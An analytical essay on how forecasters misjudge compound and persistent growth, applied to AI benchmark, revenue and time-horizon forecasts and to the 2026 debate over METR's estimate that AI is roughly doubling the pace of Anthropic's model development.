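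The answer can also depend on how long after the news one looks. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) found in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* that average forecasts of unemployment and inflation respond too little at first and later overshoot. A single slope mixes the two phases, so its sign depends on which gets more weight.

A more practical objection is that the slope may be useless to forecasters. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, went through past surveys in order, estimated the bias from the data available at each date, and used that estimate to correct the next forecast. The corrections would generally have made forecasts worse. They think the main reason is that biases change over time. One exception was the tendency to forecast interest rates that were too high, which was stable enough to correct.

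### Simple rules as a benchmark

Another way to judge forecasters is to compare their forecasts with those of mechanical rules. This requires only one forecast of each outcome, so it suits surveys in which nobody revised their forecasts. Suppose a quantity grew by 40% the year before last and 50% last year, and now stands at 100. Four simple rules give very different forecasts.

| Rule | Growth in the coming years | After one year | After five years |
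|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Damped trend | 40%, 32%, 26% and so on, falling by a fifth each year | 140 | 325 |
| Constant growth rate | 50% every year | 150 | 759 |
| Rising growth rate | 60%, 70%, 80% and so on | 160 | 1,860 |

If a forecaster's predictions are usually below the constant-growth rule and less accurate than it, she has been expecting growth to fade too soon or compounding it incorrectly. If they are usually above the damped trend and less accurate than it, she has been expecting growth to last too long. The last three rules give such similar one-year forecasts that ordinary noise can determine which is most accurate. Their five-year forecasts are far apart, but take five years to check.

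Scoring forecasts in ordinary units favours cautious rules, because a forecast of a positive quantity can't be too low by more than the outcome itself but can be too high by any amount. If the outcome is 400, guesses of 200 and 800 are both wrong by a factor of two, but the second misses by twice as many units. Measuring errors as ratios or in logarithms is fairer for growth.

An analyst must choose the rules before seeing the outcomes, because some rule will always look good afterwards. The damped trend above levels off at about six times the present quantity, so choosing it means forecasting a plateau. With damping of 5% a year instead of 20%, it would be much closer to constant growth. Assuming a rising growth rate would have worked well for world population in the 1950s and terribly by the 1990s. The analyst should fix in advance the amount of damping, the number of past years used to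 measure the trend, and the dates of the comparison.

The rules must also use only the figures that people had at the time. Profumo (2018) did this when he compared professional forecasts for the euro area with simple models, because statistical offices often revise economic data later. He also warns that the small number of past surveys makes the standard test for comparing forecast accuracy less reliable. The same problems arise with AI, where the record is shorter still and METR has changed its set of tasks.

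Another weakness of simple rules is that someone who doubts the trend will last can give almost the same answer as someone who can't do the arithmetic. The damped trend gives 325 after five years, and a person who expects growth to stay at 50% but forgets to compound gives 350.

### Asking for the rate and the endpoint

To separate them, a researcher can ask each person two questions: how fast will the quantity grow each year, and how large will it be at the end? Compounding the first answer gives an implied endpoint, which splits the total miss into two parts:

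outcome/stated endpoint = (outcome/implied endpoint) × (implied endpoint/stated endpoint).

The first part measures the persistence error, though it will also include any bad luck. The second measures the compounding error. Suppose the quantity grows from 100 to 759 in five years, and two people had forecast the following:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth per year | 40% | 20% |
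| Implied endpoint | 538 | 249 |
| Stated endpoint | 300 | 249 |
| Shortfall from expecting too little growth | 1.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Shortfall from compounding | 1.8-fold | None |
| Total shortfall | 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold |

A lesson in compound interest would help the first person but not the second, who needs better evidence about how long growth lasts.

Answering one of the two questions can change the answer to the other. Someone who has just written down a growth rate may compound it more carefully, as the Americans in Lammers and colleagues' study did when they predicted coronavirus cases in steps. Asking half the people for the endpoint first would show how large this effect is. Letting people use a spreadsheet could remove the compounding error, so the researcher has to decide whether to test unaided intuition or the way people forecast at work.

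Uncertainty can also make correct answers look inconsistent. A forecaster might think that a quantity starting at 100 is equally likely to grow by 20% or 80% a year for five years. She expects 50% growth on average, which implies an endpoint of 759. But the two possible endpoints are 249 and 1,890, which average about 1,069. If she answers 50% and 1,069, both answers are correct, because fast growth raises the average endpoint more than slow growth lowers it. Asking for medians, the values that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, largely avoids the problem.

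Asking for each year's growth separately also reveals how long people expect a change to last. Suppose growth is normally 40% but has just reached 70%. Someone who forecasts 58% for next year and about 51% for the year after expects three-fifths of the excess to remain each year. A researcher can compare that fraction with how quickly past surges faded. When Angeletos and colleagues made this comparison for unemployment and inflation, they found that forecasters expected changes to last longer than they actually did. Researchers using real data have to estimate the true persistence, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues could set it in their experiments.

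### When growth slows and when it speeds up

Someone who projects recent growth forward will guess too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up, while someone who only underestimates compounding will guess too low in both cases. In the next table, a quantity has just grown by 50% to reach 100. Over the next five years it grows by either 30% a year, reaching 371, or 70% a year, reaching 1,420.

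| Forecaster | If growth slows to 30% | If growth rises to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 50% to last and compounds correctly | 759, too high | 759, too low |
| Foresees the new rate but doesn't compound | 250, too low | 450, too low |
| Expects 50% to last and doesn't compound | 350, slightly too low | 350, far too low |
| Expects growth to fade by a fifth each year | 325, too low | 325, too low |

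Only the first forecaster's errors change sign. The third also chases the trend, but her poor arithmetic hides it unless growth slows sharply. The fourth compounds correctly but is too doubtful. So a forecaster whose errors always have the same sign may have a bias other than a compounding error, and finding out requires the two-part question.

A trend-chaser can also be confused with someone who never updates her forecast, because both guess too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up. To tell them apart, one can sort the forecasts by what happened before people made them. After an unusually good year, a trend-chaser will tend to guess too high and someone who ignores the news too low. After a bad year, the errors reverse.

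Shleifer reports that finance chiefs at large American companies were too optimistic about their own companies' earnings growth when profits had recently been high, and too pessimistic when profits had been low. His data on stock analysts show the same pattern. Exponential growth bias alone can't explain this, since it would not make anyone too optimistic.

A constant bias can hide a reversal in the sign of a forecaster's errors. The stock analysts in Chan and colleagues' study were too optimistic even about the companies they rated lowest, though less so than about their favourites. Subtracting the average of the two errors from each would leave one positive and the other negative. The comparison also needs data from both slowdowns and accelerations, and METR's time horizons have not yet shown a clear slowdown.

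### Surprises with a common cause

Good forecasters are sometimes badly wrong. Suppose half of all forecasters are biased towards low guesses, and the outcome is at least twice the forecast 40% of the time for biased forecasters and 15% of the time for unbiased ones. After one such outcome, the chance that a forecaster is biased rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. After three independent ones, it is 95%. If all three have the same cause and always occur together, the chance stays at 73%, because the second and third add no information.

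In Bordalo and colleagues' data, for example, the average forecast was too high in all nine interest-rate series, by between 0.41 and 0.54 percentage points. The researchers attribute these misses to a single event, a decades-long fall in interest rates to which forecasters only partly adjusted, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. The misses show that forecasters were slow to accept that trend, but not how the same people would handle a trend that was about to end.

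AI benchmarks have the same problem, since one new training method can raise scores on dozens of them in the same year. If the errors in n forecasts all vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as informative as

n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 20/16.2, or about 1.2. Adding another 20 benchmarks of the same kind would raise it by less than 0.02, while a second surprise with an unrelated cause would add a full independent observation.

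## Which way AI forecasts have missed

Since early 2025, most people who forecast AI's benchmark scores and revenue, including experts and professional forecasters, have guessed too low. Some well-known forecasts were too high, including the *AI 2027* scenario, several predictions by company leaders for specific dates, and many promises about driverless cars. The low guesses all come from one period of fast growth, and many concern mathematics and programming, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than their number suggests.

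### Benchmarks, revenue and use at work

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

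Todd draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts included 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so fewer than half were computer scientists or worked in industry. The experts' median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

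The table gives the forecasts that Todd scored. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
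| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

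Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Revenue is the one quantity he may have overestimated. He predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, though his range included lower figures.

The forecasts of the 80% time horizon show most clearly what kind of mistake people made. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 25 minutes. The previous best was o3's 20 minutes, about four months earlier. The next table projects GPT-5's figure forward 17 months under different assumptions.

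| Assumption | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five more minutes every four months | 46 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months, the older trend | 2.2 hours |
| Most forecasters | 3 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |
| Doubling every four months, the faster trend | 7.9 hours |

A forecast of three hours is about four times higher than a straight-line projection. It implies a doubling every six months, so these forecasters did account for compound growth. They apparently expected growth to slow most of the way back to its older rate, which was a persistence error. AI reached the three-hour mark eight months earlier than forecast, but METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the exact pace is uncertain.

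### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest miss was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

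LEAP's experts were also too cautious. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Compounding and persistence errors can't fully explain this miss, because nobody knew how much ability such a proof would require. Todd misjudged both how far AI had to go and how quickly it would get there. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, and he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast.

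More than 1,000 researchers answered the survey, and their answers are good evidence of what the field expected in 2024. But the same event was used to judge all of their forecasts, so the survey provides only one observation of whether AI researchers usually guess too low.

### Todd's explanations for his own errors

Todd names two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one, but growth stayed on the faster one. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that growth would speed up again.

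Placing a forecast halfway between two trends can be reasonable. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5.5-fold. Over 21 months, the threefold rate multiplies the horizon by about 7, the midpoint by 20 and the tenfold rate by 56. The middle forecast is therefore too low by a factor of 2.9 if tenfold growth continues, and too high by the same factor if growth returns to threefold. If a forecaster thought these two outcomes equally likely, no other forecast would have had a smaller expected error on the logarithmic scale.

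Whether Todd made a mistake therefore depends on what he could have known in early 2025 about how long the faster growth would last. His forecast was too low, but it would have been too high if growth had slowed.

The same post predicts that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because of how AI companies divide their computing budgets. They had been moving more of their computing into reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes up a small part of the budget, a company can increase the computing it uses for this much faster than the total budget grows. Once it takes up a large part, the two have to grow at similar rates. In October 2026 Todd still saw growth on the faster trend.

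Todd's second mistake was about compounding. He hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Suppose a score has risen from 5% to 10% in the past year. The table shows three ways to continue the trend. In the last column, the odds of success, rather than the score, grow by the same factor every year.

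| Years ahead | Add 5 points a year | Double every year | Multiply the odds by 2.1 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 160% | 69% |

Adding five points a year soon makes the forecast much too low. Doubling works well for low scores but eventually exceeds the maximum score, so Todd's correction is only safe near the bottom of the scale.

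Misreading the scale probably doesn't explain his whole miss on FrontierMath, because his forecasts of 32% for 2026 and 97% for 2030 already had the score climbing through the steep middle of its S-curve. He had the approximate shape of the curve right but expected the climb to take far longer. He expected the odds of success to rise about 69-fold in three to four years, but they rose about 23-fold in the nine months after the end of 2025.

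Todd was forecasting the score itself, so whether 32% was too low doesn't depend on Lewis's objection that AI ability has no scale with equal steps. The objection does make it hard to say whether Todd was more wrong about FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

### Forecasts that were too high

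*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% with more data. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%. A year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

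The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model scored 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, while even this aggressive scenario had predicted only $38 billion for the largest AI company.

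Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of their central model but only 0.66 times the pace shown in their original published graph, which contained an error. The result also depends on whether similar predictions are grouped before averaging. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure.

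Todd points out that the scenario showed the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Someone might think 2027 is the most likely year for a breakthrough and still think it will probably come later, because it could happen in any of many later years. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't mean the median forecasts were too early.

Forecasts for 2025 in a separate survey missed in both directions. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

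Some expectations for 2025 were met a few months late. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August of that year. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Company leaders have also named dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts by August 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The fourth miss was researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one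 correct forecast was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A success rate of one in five is less bad than it sounds, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and its grades can reveal only the error of predicting events too soon. If someone predicts an event by 2030 and it happens in 2026, the forecast counts as correct, even though the forecaster may have expected a much longer wait. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months arrives in six to 18 months.

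Amodei's prediction is an example. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2026 that many companies and teams had essentially reached the point where AI writes all their code. He adds that, contrary to what many people expected, software output did not explode and engineers did not become obsolete. Companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much better off users are. People can therefore underestimate how soon AI will reach a milestone while overestimating how much will change when it does.

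Driverless cars are an earlier example of a technology that took longer than companies forecast. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but it closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

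Such forecasts can fail even when the technology improves as fast as the forecaster expects. Suppose a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles and this distance doubles every year. If the car can go without a driver once it averages 32,000 miles between instances of help, it will be ready in five years. If it has to average a million miles, it will take ten. A forecaster who knows the growth rate and compounds it correctly can still be five years early if she underestimates how reliable the car has to be.

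### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Reliability is also central to Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research at OpenAI and Google. Naam doesn't usually doubt fast trends, and the introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, says that by 2011 he had foreseen the boom in solar power.

Naam's starkest comparison uses an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's chart for the best AI in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The earlier ratios of 33 and 41 come from comparing the same models. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of more than 100, but his comparison with it depends on which curve one uses, because the published graph contains an error.

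OpenAI's results allow a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows of the table come from drawing a success curve like METR's through each month's two results, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
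|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio is based on, so his estimate for OpenAI is plausible. But the 16 minutes comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour ones to reach 80% success, and a slightly steeper curve would give a much longer horizon. If OpenAI's 50% horizon were five times its 80% horizon, as is typical on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon in October would be about 28 minutes.

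The choice of 80% also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. In this calculation, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which supports Naam's claim of slow growth. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling every five months. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the estimated curve also became flatter, so the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time increased only a little.

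Tasks that no agent could complete would flatten the curve in this way. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, badly explained or abandoned by the researcher, agents could never complete more than 80% of them, however capable they became. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. METR avoids most of this problem by using tasks that people have completed or that its staff have designed to be possible.

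The two kinds of data differ in other ways. For METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Not every intervention is a sign of limited ability, since a researcher may intervene because she has changed her mind rather than because the agent is stuck.

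Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warned in November that those choices may have changed. Such a change could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. If monitoring went from a fifth of these two kinds of task to half, the combined success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

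Naam's comparison is good evidence that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean AI can reliably do equally long pieces of real research. It doesn't show that forecasters overestimated METR's measurements, which rose faster than most forecasters expected. A forecaster could underestimate the benchmark results and still overestimate how much real work AI would be able to do.

### One fast period and similar questions

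The low benchmark forecasts have several possible explanations. Some forecasters may have miscalculated compound growth, as Todd says he did. Others may have expected the faster growth to fade, as the three-hour forecast suggests. A trend-chaser would also have guessed too low, because growth sped up, and so would a careful forecaster who was unlucky. Telling these explanations apart requires the kinds of tests described in the previous section, including data from a period when growth slows.

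The choice of questions also makes forecasts more likely to be too low. People who set forecasting questions prefer new benchmarks on which AI still does badly, because there is little to forecast once scores are near 100%. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast made when that score is 5% can be too low by up to 95 points, but too high only by the improvement it predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores started above 70%, forecasters guessed too high.

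Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted and where a computer can check the answers. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all mainly test these skills. If errors in forecasting the three have a correlation of 0.8, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent observations. Revenue and use at work are different kinds of evidence, but better models probably raised those too.

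The ranking of forecasters may not last either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held a tournament on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions resolvable by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. The experts' advantage in Todd's comparison could come from knowing more about AI, or from having been more optimistic in a period when optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate.

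Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Someone who guesses low about everything would have been right too, so this doesn't show that most forecasters judge the economy better than they judge benchmarks.

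## The 2026 dispute over whether AI is speeding up its own development

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Some well-known forecasters then predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and critics accused them of revising their forecasts too quickly. People on both sides often treat three claims as one: that Anthropic's progress has sped up, that AI is the main cause, and that the speed-up will compound. The public evidence is fairly good for the first claim and much weaker for the second, and there is very little evidence either way on the third.

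### The speed-up of 2024

Progress had already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

AI assistance probably didn't cause that change. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the change came at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. Popst suggests that companies had begun to scale up new training methods from a very low base, which would speed up progress only temporarily.

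To find the shape of the acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data on each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, the shape of the 1960 population curve. On the three measures that sped up, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so it isn't clear from the data which shape is right. On the fourth measure, where models have no outside tools and get five attempts to submit working code, a single straight line fitted best.

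According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Its figures show no second speed-up by the middle of 2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini, in September 2024, and GPT-5, in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. METR's finding therefore concerns a further acceleration at one company, partly in models it had not released.

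### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

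The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier period begins around the 2024 speed-up, so the baseline already includes most of it.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
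| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% range accounts for noise within one method of analysis. The second row shows how much the result depends on the method, and its lower end implies hardly any acceleration.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of its reasons, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which Anthropic said could have helped other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might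 remain unsure even if they saw all of it.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra describes the policy, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a document published in August, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

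METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The 95% range is 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two.

### Whether progress has become faster

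Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on the AECI result. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. The table shows three measures of Anthropic's pace after that date, each ending with a different model.

| Last model counted | Score | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Relative to the earlier pace |
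|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) | 161.6 | 18.0 | 1.4 times |

All three results point to a faster pace, but a single model released twelve days later raises the estimate from 1.3 to 1.7. Fable 5's own score is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

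OpenAI's public models show no such change. They gained about 17 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024, to GPT-5, and about 16.5 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026. Anthropic was three points behind GPT-5 when it released Sonnet 4.5, and Fable 5 took a narrow lead over OpenAI's best model. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up with OpenAI.

METR acknowledges that an unusually slow earlier period could have inflated its estimate. It also gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide to real ability.

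Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and an unchanged pace otherwise. He replies that the unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good reason to take METR's figure more seriously than a calculation from public scores, although outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

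Revenue growth has accelerated too, but it's a poor check. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

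Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. If AI is the main cause today, it must therefore be making human researchers much more productive. Much of the public argument is about whether researchers have become that much more productive.

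Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall speed to the speed of the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, which gets more out of the same compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute stays on its old path, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.
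2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). Making it two to three times faster with no extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

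A tenfold speed-up here means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. This would be worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to what her argument requires.

Her second step assumes that Anthropic's experimental compute kept to its earlier trend. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. He calculates that if Anthropic's experimental compute grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would run 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

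Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. The next table applies the formula to a case where software must improve 2.5 times as fast, and leaves out the extra effort that harder ideas would require.

| Experimental compute | Researchers must work |
|---|---|
| On its old trend | 5.3 times as fast |
| Twice the trend level | 3.0 times as fast |
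| Increased by the same factor as researchers' speed | 2.5 times as fast |

A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once extra computing power is taken into account.

The public figures don't show whether Anthropic increased its experimental compute this much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes other uses, such as running models for customers. Fourfold growth is close to Anthropic's average since 2023, when it spent $433 million, so the total shows no sign of a break from trend.

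The dispute also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, someone could reasonably credit AI with both the higher productivity and the extra computing power. Separating the two matters more for predictions, because experiments need chips and money, and the supply of these can't grow as quickly as a company can copy an improved program.

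### How much faster researchers work

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli earlier used a figure of 7 to show that AI could account for the acceleration, but he now considers even 7 implausible because of the trade-offs it implies.

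In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 7 times faster has the same effect as multiplying experimental compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 10.8. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its best AI models. By a similar calculation, it should also prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree to either trade.

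OpenAI asked its own researchers how much they would sacrifice to have the newest models rather than GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In the formula, giving up 30% of the compute corresponds to a speed-up of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster, though he expects the true effect to be larger.

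The comparison with 12 isn't quite fair, because researchers were asked to assume they still had GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025. If that model already made them 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the newest models would make them about twice as fast, which is still far below 12. The surveys also come from different companies, whose researchers may benefit to different degrees.

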